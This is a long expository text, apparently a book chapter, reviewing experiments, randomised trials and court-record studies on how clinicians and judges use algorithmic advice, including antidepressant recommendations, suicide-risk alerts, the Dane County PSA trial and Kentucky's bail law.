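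Five experts had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. A clinician's score for a case was the rating of the drug she picked. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and twelve with it. The recommended drug was one of the best choices in eight of the twelve and one of the worst in the other four. One bad recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease.

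Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice. With right advice they averaged 0.384, an improvement small enough to be chance. With wrong advice they averaged 0.299, a statistically significant drop. Over all twelve cases, clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, so it made no overall difference. A clinician who had followed every recommendation would have scored 0.667.

Jacobs and colleagues also varied the explanation that came with the advice. Some cases had none. Some had a placebo, a sentence saying only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. Others came with four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation, or with experts' rules of thumb, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia.

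| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians did worst when wrong advice came with the four facts, and this was the only combination that differed significantly from having no advice. Explanations failed to protect clinicians from bad advice in this experiment. The differences between explanations were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment does not quite establish that simple explanations make people defer more.

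A list of facts may not help because the facts are true of the patient, which makes the recommendation look tailored to him whether it is good or bad. If a program recommends venlafaxine and lists the patient's low mood and poor sleep, the psychiatrist can confirm both and still overlook his heart disease. Rules of thumb at least give her something to disagree with.

Green and Chen's measure of influence gives a rough idea of how much the clinicians deferred to the advice. When the advice was wrong, their score fell 16% of the way to 0, the score they would have had if they had followed all of it. When the advice was right, their score rose 4% of the way to 1, the score for following all of that advice. The clinicians mostly ignored the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

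Clinicians who said they knew nothing about machine learning picked the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Greater familiarity also went with worse choices, higher confidence and a higher opinion of the advice's usefulness, which would be odd if the second group had been sceptical because they understood how such models fail. Some of those who claimed familiarity may have been clicking through without much thought. The researchers had recruited through social media over two days, with a $20 gift card for each participant, and 44% of the sample claimed to be very or extremely familiar with machine learning.

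### Recognising bad advice and acting on it

Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones, at 3.40 against 3.52 on a five-point scale. But they were about as confident in the choices they made after wrong advice as in those they made without advice.

A 2023 experiment found a much clearer reaction. Its 83 participants were psychiatrists and trainees, most of them at one large Canadian hospital. They read notes on four visits by an invented patient with depression, along with a summary of each note and a treatment recommendation. Half believed an AI system had written the summaries and recommendations, and the other half believed the patient's own psychiatrist had. For two of the visits, the recommendation went against clinical guidelines. One of these recommendations was to reduce the dose of a drug that was working.

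Participants rated the right recommendations at 3.37 out of 5 on average and the wrong ones at 1.80, so they had little trouble recognising bad advice in a case they had just read closely. They rated right recommendations at 3.61 if they thought a colleague had written them and 3.13 if they thought they came from AI. The supposed author made no significant difference to their ratings of wrong recommendations.

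This is a mild form of algorithm aversion, and it applied to the correct advice. But the psychiatrists only rated the recommendations and did not choose treatments. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians also rated wrong advice lower, yet they still made worse choices after seeing it. A hospital that asks its staff whether they trust a tool will not learn how the tool affects their decisions.

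### A wrong label that seems to come true

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether clinicians catch a bad tool once they have seen enough patients. They asked 105 physicians to decide, for each of 60 fictitious patients, whether to give an experimental drug. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

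The labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. A physician could have worked this out by comparing treated and untreated patients under each label. On a scale from 0 to 100, the correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 50 for both groups.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. Their views of AI in general and of this system's reliability made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

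Their own decisions had made the label look right. At these rates of treatment, the expected results for each 30 patients are as follows.

| Label | Treated | Treated patients who recover | Untreated patients who recover | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 26.8 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 19.4 of 30 (65%) |
| Less sensitive | 16.7 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 14.4 of 30 (48%) |

Patients labelled "highly sensitive" got better more often, as the system had predicted, because physicians had treated more of them. The false label would therefore look true to a physician who simply remembered which patients got better. The opposite happens with a correct warning of violence, which looks false when a clinician acts on it and prevents the violence.

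In the second experiment by Vinas and colleagues, 118 other physicians decided which patients should get a drug that had no effect; 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. The correct rating was 0 for both. To see that, they would have had to pay attention to the untreated patients who recovered.

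A suicide model could mislead a ward in a similar way. If staff ask flagged patients about suicidal thoughts every day and other patients once a week, they will find more suicidal thoughts among the flagged patients even if the flags are random.

### Recommendations and flags

How people respond to a warning may also depend on whether it recommends an action. *Just Following AI Orders* describes an experiment in which clinicians and members of the public read about mental health emergencies and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, neither group's decisions showed bias. When a biased algorithm recommended a response, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

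The researchers then replaced the recommendation with a descriptive flag, which gave information about the case but no advice. People who saw the flags went back to deciding as they had without advice.

In court, the closest equivalent would be to show the judge a score without a recommendation. She would then have to work out for herself what to do with the score, and in doing so she may consider whether it fits the defendant.

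But the flags worked in this experiment because the algorithm was biased and people were unbiased without it, so the best possible result was to leave their decisions unchanged. If a model were better than the people using it, a flag that left their decisions unchanged would be a failure. Vinas's physicians also saw only a label, with no advice on whom to treat, yet it changed their decisions. So a description can be harmful, particularly when it implies an obvious action and people have little else to go on.

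### Whether clinicians really defer more

On a first reading, these experiments suggest that clinicians defer to wrong advice, while lay people playing the judge mostly ignore advice. Wrong recommendations led psychiatrists to choose worse drugs and physicians to believe that a useless drug worked. But the lay people in Grgić-Hlača's experiment left more than nine in ten of their predictions unchanged after seeing the advice.

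Expertise is unlikely to be the reason, because Vinas and colleagues had earlier run their experiments with members of the public, who made the same mistakes as the physicians. The biased recommendations about calling the police also influenced both clinicians and non-experts. Medical training did not protect people from bad advice in these studies, but nothing suggests it made them more vulnerable.

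The contrast owes more to how the researchers reported their results. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues counted every prediction, including the 72% where the participant already agreed with the program. When participants disagreed with the program, they switched to its answer 23% of the time. They did about as well as chance at choosing when to switch, so they must have switched from right answers to wrong ones at roughly that rate. The clinicians choosing antidepressants moved 16% of the way towards wrong advice. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think the clinicians deferred more. Green and Chen's participants, also lay people, gave the score more weight than either group.

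The task probably matters too. People who read a defendant's age, charge and record can form their own view before they look at the advice. Vinas's physicians knew nothing about a patient except the AI's label, and the disease was fictitious, so they had no medical knowledge to check the label against. It was reasonable for them to trust the label at first, but a mistake to keep trusting it after 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues add that most physicians learn to follow validated protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody had told these physicians that the system was untested. Grgić-Hlača's participants, by contrast, saw a reminder with every case that the program was wrong about a third of the time.

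### From written cases to real ones

Most participants in the court experiments were ordinary members of the public, and no defendant's freedom depended on their answers. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) also points out that they made only predictions, not decisions. A judge who accepts that a man has a 40% chance of rearrest still has to choose whether to jail him. She may resist a score that participants would have accepted, and real judges often override recommendations.

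The result also depends on how many errors were planted. In the antidepressant experiment, one in three recommendations was among the worst available, which is a high error rate for a tool that a hospital would buy. At that rate, the small gains from right advice and the larger losses from wrong advice cancelled out. If only one in ten had been wrong, the same gains and losses would have left clinicians slightly better off, with an average of about 0.376 instead of 0.357. This assumes that the gain from right advice was not due to chance, and that people respond to rare errors as they do to common ones, though they might well be less alert to rare ones. Jacobs and colleagues attributed each recommendation to a different model, so their clinicians could not grow used to a reliable one and stop checking.

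The experiments also leave out the main reason for having a human check the score, which is that a person may know something the model doesn't. In Green and Chen's study, participants saw the five facts the model used, plus race and gender. They couldn't listen to a lawyer or question the defendant, so they had almost no information beyond the model's, and the best they could do was copy the score. A fairer test of a judge would include a few cases that mention a decisive fact the model lacks, such as a hospital record explaining two missed hearings, and many cases where the extra detail is irrelevant, such as the defendant having a supportive mother. Researchers could then count how often the judge departed from the score for each kind of detail.

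## Randomised trials in a working court and working clinics

A court can decide at random whether a judge sees a risk score, but it cannot plant wrong advice in a real defendant's file. Dane County, Wisconsin, had just started using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when it began a trial of this kind, which ran from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) say they believe it was the first randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects real decisions in criminal courts.

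### First hearings in Dane County

At a first hearing, a court commissioner decides whether the arrestee can leave on a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or must deposit cash bail. A clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and court staff gave the commissioner a printout only for even-numbered cases. It showed the three PSA scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. Prosecutors did not know which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

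The commissioner also had information that the PSA did not use. She always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes told her how long the arrestee had lived in the area and whether he had a job or family there, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest.

A comparison of the years before and after the county introduced the PSA would have been hard to interpret. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the county was also bringing arrestees to court sooner and making text message reminders of hearings more widely available. These changes affected both groups in the trial equally.

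### How random advice reveals a change in errors

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) counts a signature bond as an error if the person is then arrested for a new crime. It counts cash bail as a false positive error if the person would not have been arrested after release on a signature bond. Nobody can observe what would have happened on a signature bond to the people who got cash bail, which is the selective labels problem again.

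To illustrate the method, here are the counts that Imai and colleagues published for 1,891 people in the first year of the trial.

| Decision and result | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 |

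The bottom row contains an unknown number of false positives. Of the 238 people given cash bail without a printout, 53 were later arrested, but this does not show what any of them would have done on a signature bond.

Because chance decided who was in each group, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Call this share *s*. Everyone in it either got a signature bond, which was correct, or got cash bail, which was unnecessary:

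*s* = correct signature bonds + unnecessary cash bail

If correct signature bonds rise by 0.7 points and *s* stays the same, unnecessary cash bail must fall by 0.7 points. The other kind of error, a signature bond followed by an arrest, fell by 1.1 points. Total errors therefore fell by about 1.7 points (not 1.8, because of rounding).

The calculation does not use the value of *s*. If 65% of arrestees would have stayed out of trouble, the commissioner was wrong in about 35% of cases without the printout and 33% with it. If 75% would have, she was wrong in about 45% and 43%. We cannot tell from the trial which pair of figures is right, but the difference is about two percentage points either way.

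This works only if the printout affects what arrestees do solely through the commissioner's decision. If she told a man that his score was high and the news frightened him into behaving better, the two groups would no longer have the same *s*.

The printout in one case must also not influence decisions in other cases. This is harder to be sure of, because the same commissioner decided cases in both groups. After reading several hundred printouts, a commissioner might learn which facts raise a score and apply that knowledge to odd-numbered cases. The groups would then look more alike, which could hide a benefit. Ben-Michael and colleagues include only each defendant's first arrest in the study, but this would not stop a commissioner from learning. They also cite earlier tests that found no sign that printouts influenced decisions in other cases.

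### What the printout changed

Without the printout, the commissioner's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. With it, she agreed about 5.6 percentage points more often, so she still disagreed with the recommendation in roughly one case in four. When they differed, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher than her decision.

Greiner and colleagues found that the commissioner required cash bail less often, or set it lower, when the printout indicated low risk, and generally did the opposite when it indicated high risk. These shifts were mild. The type and amount of bail also varied much less from case to case. The researchers found no significant difference in missed court dates, new arrests, days in jail before trial or the racial fairness of decisions.

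Imai and colleagues report suggestive evidence that the printout may have affected decisions about women and men differently. The share of women who got a signature bond was 79% without the printout and 84% with it, while for men it was 74% without and 72% with. Only 400 of the arrestees were women. If the effect is real, it is surprising, because the PSA does not take sex into account.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the printout made no significant difference to the commissioner's total errors or to either kind of error. This was also true for men, women, white and non-white arrestees separately.

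The trial could easily have missed a small improvement. Based on the counts above, the 1.7-point fall in errors has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, though Ben-Michael and colleagues' statistical adjustments should narrow it somewhat. Agreement with the PSA rose by only 5.6 points. If the printout had changed only 5.6% of decisions and corrected an error each time, the improvement would still have been within that margin. So the trial is good evidence against a large benefit or harm, but the commissioner did not change her decisions enough for either to be likely.

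They also checked whether seeing the recommendation helped the commissioner decide when to override it. If it had, a larger share of the people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail should have received a signature bond and stayed out of trouble. They found no clear improvement.

### The commissioner against the PSA alone

No arrestee in the trial had his bail set by the PSA alone. Researchers can still calculate what it would have recommended in every case and compare that with what the commissioner did. Suppose that they disagree in 300 of 1,000 cases:

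| PSA's recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the commissioner's | Either | 700 | Both right or both wrong |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 200 | 140 had no new arrest, 60 had one |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 100 | Unknown |

The 700 cases in which the commissioner and the PSA agreed do not affect the comparison. In another 200 cases, the records show which of the two was right. Following the PSA in these cases would have meant unnecessary cash bail for 140 people whom the commissioner correctly released, and would have avoided 60 of her errors.

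Nobody knows what the arrestees in the last 100 cases would have done on a signature bond. The PSA would have made 100 fewer errors in these cases if all of them would have stayed out of trouble, and 100 more if none would have. Over all 1,000 cases, the PSA would therefore have made between 20 fewer errors and 180 more.

That range is too wide to show which was more accurate. But even on the assumption most favourable to the PSA, it would have imposed 40 more unnecessary cash bails than the commissioner (140 minus 100). The range is narrower when there are fewer cases in the bottom row. Random assignment narrows it further, because some people similar to those in the bottom row got signature bonds in the other group.

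Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would have imposed significantly more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did. It would not have made significantly fewer errors of the opposite kind, failing to impose cash bail when it was needed. Its total error rate was also significantly higher than the commissioner's for non-white arrestees.

For all arrestees together, the result depends on how harmful an unnecessary cash bail is compared with releasing someone who is then arrested. The analysis covered ratios of the first harm to the second from 0.01 to 100. The commissioner was clearly better than the PSA when the ratio was at least 1.78, and neither was clearly better below that.

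The paper's abstract states more simply that replacing the judge with an algorithm makes decisions worse. But many people would consider a new crime worse than an unnecessary cash bail, and for them the trial did not settle whether the algorithm's decisions are worse than the judge's.

The comparison also favours whoever is more lenient. If the two errors are equally bad, cash bail makes sense only for someone whose chance of a new arrest is above 50%. About 30% of the people who got signature bonds were arrested again. Giving everyone a signature bond would have produced fewer errors than the commissioner made if fewer than half of the people she gave cash bail would have been arrested again on a signature bond. It might well have produced fewer errors than both she and the PSA did.

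So the PSA may have done badly because Dane County's table converted its scores into cash bail too readily, even if the scores ranked people well. The same scores with a higher threshold might have beaten the commissioner. The New York simulations avoided this problem by comparing judges and an algorithm that released the same number of people. Angelova and colleagues also held the release rate constant, which may partly explain why they reached the opposite result in a mid-Atlantic city.

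The commissioner clearly did not defer to the PSA. Her decisions were better than its recommendations, and her leniency spared people cash bail they did not need. But seeing the PSA printout did not measurably improve her accuracy.

### The same test with a language model

The method can compare the commissioner with any system that makes a recommendation in every case, even one the court never used. In their September 2025 paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with the open-source language model Llama 3. They gave it the facts the PSA uses for each arrestee and asked it to choose between release and cash bail.

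Llama 3 would have imposed much more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner, overall and among men, women, white and non-white arrestees. It generally would not have made significantly fewer of the other errors.

This is weak evidence about language models in general. The paper does not specify which version of Llama 3 the researchers used or when they ran it, and much stronger models have since appeared. Llama 3 also lacked the police officer's account and the lawyers' arguments, so the test does not show what a model would do with the commissioner's information.

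### When to show the advice and when to follow it

A tool that does not help on average might still help with some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for rules that would identify those cases from the three PSA scores.

To decide when to show the commissioner the recommendation, the researchers compared her errors with and without the printout at each combination of scores, then chose the rule that would minimise errors overall. The rule had to be consistent. For example, if the recommendation was shown at one level of risk, it also had to be shown at higher levels. The best rule was to show it only when the person had the violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and new arrests.

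Another rule covers when the commissioner should follow the recommendation instead of her own judgement. The trial could only set limits on how well the PSA would do alone, so the rule is cautious and keeps her decision unless the PSA would do better even on the least favourable assumption about the unobserved outcomes. Again, the PSA met this standard only for people with the violence flag and fairly high scores.

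Neither rule would change much. Showing the recommendation only in those cases would reduce errors by about 1 in 100 compared with never showing it. The rule for following it would improve the worst-case result by about 4 in 1,000. A court might reasonably decide that these gains don't justify running the tool.

Under the rule for following advice, the commissioner might do better to follow the tool only in the most serious cases. This also conflicts with the usual argument for human oversight, that human judgement matters most in those cases. One explanation could be that someone with a long record and a violence flag is likely enough to be arrested that few other facts would change the decision. The effects are so small that the result could also be due to chance.

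### How far the Dane County results extend

The analysis covers one county and about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings. They say the same judge decided the cases with and without the printout. Another judge might have followed the PSA much more often, or overridden it in different cases. More cases from the same courtroom would make the estimates more precise but not show how other judges behave.

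Cash bail is also a rough proxy for jail. Some people pay it and go home, while others get a signature bond but stay in jail, for example because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them. The analysis treats bail of $200 and bail of $20,000 as the same decision. It also counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have been arrested again after release on a signature bond, even if he pays the bail and commits the same crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both cash bail and a signature bond, which they could not estimate without stronger assumptions.

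*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) cites the Dane County trial among several experiments and argues that researchers running them do not necessarily account for the distinctive features of prediction tools, such as the threshold. Dane County tested one set of scores with one table of recommendations, so the trial cannot show whether a more lenient table, or a printout with scores and no recommendation, would have helped the commissioner more.

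### Suicide alerts in neurology clinics

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known randomised trial of a suicide model in clinics, reported in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*. Its narrower aim was to test two ways of showing clinicians a warning from the Vanderbilt model, whose accuracy Walsh's team had earlier measured on live records. According to Wilimitis and colleagues, the model is a random forest trained on 3,250 confirmed suicide attempts and 12,695 patients with no history of one. It had been running since 2019 without clinicians seeing its predictions.

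The trial took place in three neurology clinics between August 2022 and February 2023. Some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk of suicide, but not all the clinics routinely asked patients about suicide. When a patient checked in, the model estimated the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the computer randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. One was a pop-up message that interrupted the clinician. The other was a line in the patient's summary panel that read "elevated suicide risk score", which opened the same message if the clinician moved the cursor over it.

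The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%, involving 561 patients and 71 clinicians.

| | Pop-up alert | Passive display |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment recorded in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The difference between the displays is far too large to be due to chance. But the main result records what clinicians clicked, and for nearly half of the visits where they chose to screen in response to the pop-up, the notes contain no assessment. The press release from Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC, 2025) says the alerts led doctors to conduct assessments in 42% of cases. The trial confirmed an assessment in only 22%, though some doctors may have asked the questions without writing down the answers.

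A year earlier, with no alerts, clinicians in the same clinics recorded an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The rate was nearly three times as high with the pop-up, but only half as high with the passive display. Clinicians in the trial could see both displays, so some may have treated the absence of a pop-up as a sign that the patient was safe. The comparison with the previous year was not randomised, though, so the drop under the passive display may have another explanation.

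The trial measured whether clinicians acted on flags, but it could not measure whether they acted on the right ones. Clinicians with the pop-up did not choose to screen in 168 of 289 visits. They may have known something about those patients that the model did not, or they may have been short of time. Clinicians could type comments into the alert, but they did so in only 40 of the 596 visits, and in only four of those did they say the alert was inappropriate for the patient.

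Outcomes could not resolve the question either. The researchers found no record of suicide attempts, episodes of suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in either group in the 30 days after each visit. A clinician who dismissed every alert would therefore have missed no recorded suicide attempt in that time.

The absence of recorded attempts also raises doubts about the model. Its average prediction for these patients was a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among 561 people. The hospital's records would not include every attempt, and a good conversation with a clinician may have prevented one or two. But clinicians chose to screen in fewer than a quarter of the flagged visits, so prevention can hardly explain why none were recorded. The model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin. The 42% response rate shows that pop-ups get clinicians to act,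 even when most of the warnings may be false.

A false alarm here usually led to a few unnecessary questions at most. The larger danger is that clinicians get so many alerts that they start to dismiss them without reading. The trial was too short to test for that, at six months, and its alerts were too infrequent, at one visit in thirteen.

### A trial large enough to count suicide attempts

Both groups in the Vanderbilt trial had the model, so it could not compare clinicians with a score to clinicians without one. The trial was also far too small to show whether the alerts prevent suicide. Suppose 0.5% of flagged patients attempt suicide within 30 days and a good alert would halve this. A trial would need about 9,400 flagged visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At their rate in the Vanderbilt trial, the three clinics would take nearly sixteen years to reach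 that number of visits.

Three large American health systems, Kaiser Permanente Northwest, HealthPartners and Henry Ford Health, have run a trial on a more suitable scale. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Every participating mental health clinic starts without the model and later begins using it, and the researchers decide at random which clinics switch first. They can then compare clinics that have the model with clinics still waiting for it over the same period, which separates the model's effect from a general rise or fall in suicide attempts.

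Patients at these clinics usually fill in a questionnaire that asks whether they have had thoughts of hurting themselves or of being better off dead. If a patient says no or skips the question, the clinician may not look into the risk any further. A flag from the model prompts a full risk assessment even if the patient denied such thoughts. The score acts as a check on the patient's answer, and the clinician still decides what care to offer.

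The main outcome is the number of suicide attempts, fatal or not, within 90 and 180 days of a visit. A fall in attempts would be the first good evidence from a randomised trial that clinicians with a suicide model do better than clinicians without one, but it would not show whether they dismissed the right flags. A clinic where staff automatically assessed every flagged patient could prevent at least as many attempts as one where staff judged each flag carefully.

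Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Evaluating Effectiveness and Implementation of a Risk Model for Suicide Prevention*, lists an enrolment of 394,000 people and a completion date of January 2026. The researchers do not appear to have published results as of early October 2026.

### Getting professionals to use a prediction at all

Vanderbilt's passive display had little effect, perhaps because clinicians could carry on without looking at it. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) also had trouble getting professionals to use a tool. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, they report a field experiment that gave new software for predicting sentences to public defenders, the lawyers who represent people who cannot afford their own. They describe the experiment as in some regards a failure and argue that such tools may change legal work more slowly than people commonly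 think.

An interview study, *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), suggests some reasons why defenders might not use such software. They said that cost, restrictive office norms, the risk to client confidentiality and the poor quality of the tools limited their use of AI. They were most hopeful about software that could transcribe and summarise large volumes of digital evidence. A lawyer can check this work against the original recording, but she cannot check a predicted sentence that way.

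## What court records and judges' own accounts show about overrides

The Dane County trial followed one commissioner's decisions, while court records cover dozens or hundreds of judges over several years, outside any experiment. But a court that introduces a risk tool usually changes other things at the same time, and judges choose whom to release. Researchers therefore look for legal rules or schedules that happen to work almost like a randomised trial, such as a rule that applies only below a certain score or a rota that assigns judges to cases.

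### Advice without new information in Kentucky

Judges usually start receiving risk scores and recommendations at the same time, so if their decisions change, either could be the cause. In Kentucky, judges received the scores first, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to measure the effect of the recommendations alone.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, filled in a checklist and phoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge decided on bail in a few minutes. The checklist gave up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 was moderate and 14 or more was high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the points.

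In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

About 90% of defendants qualified for the recommendation. Before the law, judges had spared only 32% of defendants from money bail. According to Albright, a threshold of 4 points would have matched the judges' existing practice, but the legislature chose 14. The legislature was asking for much more leniency, which the risk estimates did not require.

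Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. She used high-risk defendants as the comparison group, because a general change in judges' attitudes should have affected them too. After the law, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants spared money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%.

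She then looked at defendants close to the threshold. Someone with 13 points is hardly different from someone with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants just below the threshold money bail than those just above it. The gap was 6.5 percentage points before the law, when judges were already told that the first group was "moderate" risk and the second "high", and the second group had more felony convictions. The recommendation therefore added 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points avoided money bail, so this is an increase of roughly 40% for borderline cases.

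The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright used the border between scores of 5 and 6, where the level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. Being just on the low side of this border raised a defendant's chance of avoiding money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. The first figure is 80% of the second, so she inferred that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the remaining cases reduces her estimate of the recommendation's effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, or 30% to 40%.

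Her other check used people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no risk points. A judge can see that such people are low risk with little help from a checklist, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Kentucky's judges therefore changed many decisions because of advice that contained no new information about the defendant. Their deference was limited, however. If about 46% of eligible defendants avoided money bail after the law, judges still overrode the recommendation more than half the time. Albright measured bail decisions, not what the defendants did afterwards, so her results do not show whether the extra leniency was wise.

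Judges can also defer to mistaken advice. Albright describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, which use a formula to recommend a sentence. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommendation, and sentences shifted with those errors. Judges therefore did not fully correct the errors, although anyone who redid the calculation could have found them. Albright also mentions research on US immigration detention, where the release rate fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release people. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not have caused the whole drop.

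### Cover for a lenient decision

Albright suggests that a judge would respond to advice that contains no information because it gives her some protection from blame. If she releases a man without money bail and he is arrested again, people may blame her, but if the state had recommended his release, she can point to the recommendation.

Her model can be written as a threshold. Let *p* be the chance of misconduct if the judge doesn't require money, and *B* the blame she expects if it happens. Let *j* be the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *C* the cost to her reputation of jailing him. She requires money when *pB* is greater than *jC*, or

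*p* > *jC*/*B*

This threshold has the same form as the earlier one for detention, but it is based on harm to the judge instead of harm to the defendant or the public. Suppose that *j* is 50% and that blame for misconduct is ten times as bad for her as criticism for jailing someone. She will require money from anyone whose risk is above 5%. If a recommendation halves the blame, her threshold rises to 10%. She then releases a defendant with an 8% risk without requiring money, even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

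Some judges' statements fit this account. Albright cites a report that New York judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Advice can also make an override riskier for the decision-maker. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. A school therapist had a similar worry about letting a student go after a tool had flagged the student as high risk.

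These are anecdotes, and other explanations also fit the Kentucky figures. Some judges may have felt obliged to respect a policy that the legislature had adopted. Others may have found it easier to agree with the recommendation than to give even a two-word reason for overriding it. The data show that the recommendation had an effect of its own, but they cannot show which of these motives produced it.

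A risk tool that protects judges from blame could improve their decisions even if it assessed risk poorly. If fear of blame had led judges to jail people who were safe to release, a lenient recommendation would offset that fear. But a harsh recommendation would add to that fear, and a judge who noticed that the recommendation was wrong would need some courage to say so.

### One recommendation, unequal results by race

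An earlier version of Albright (2024) found that Kentucky's recommendation increased racial disparities, even though it was identical for everyone with the same risk level. People often hope that uniform advice will reduce such disparities. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

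If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points more likely than white defendants to get money bail, because they more often had high scores. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points, so most of it came from judges' overrides.

Individual judges need not have treated Black and white defendants differently for this to happen. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful more than 30% were. An invented example with two judges shows how this matters:

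| | White defendants | Black defendants | Rise in leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural judge | 95 | 5 | 20 points |
| City judge | 60 | 40 | 5 points |
| Average rise for white defendants | | | 14 points |
| Average rise for Black defendants | | | 7 points |

Even if each judge treats both groups alike, white defendants can gain more from a recommendation when more of them appear before judges who follow it. Something like this explains most of the Kentucky result. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference shrank by about three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation.

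Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection, though she also considers other explanations, such as differences in experience or in past rates of misconduct. The 2025 version leaves the racial analysis out of its main text, but other research supports it. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the Kentucky law, found in 2018 that judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after it, and that the rise in disparities disappeared once she accounted for differences between courts. Albright also cites research by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

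A court would have to compare its judges with one another to find this problem, because a review of any one judge's overrides might find no racial bias.

### Sixty-two judges who jailed different people from the tool

Albright's work shows that judges respond to advice, but not whether they are right to override it. Angelova and colleagues tried to answer that question for judges in the mid-Atlantic city discussed earlier. Their main result was that 90% of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and 10% did better. The abstract of their 2025 article in the Review of Economic Studies reports this result, as do the 2022 and 2023 versions. The details here come from the 2023 working paper.

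It covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had used a risk tool since the mid-2000s and had built and tested it on its own defendants. The tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention whenever the new-arrest score was 6.

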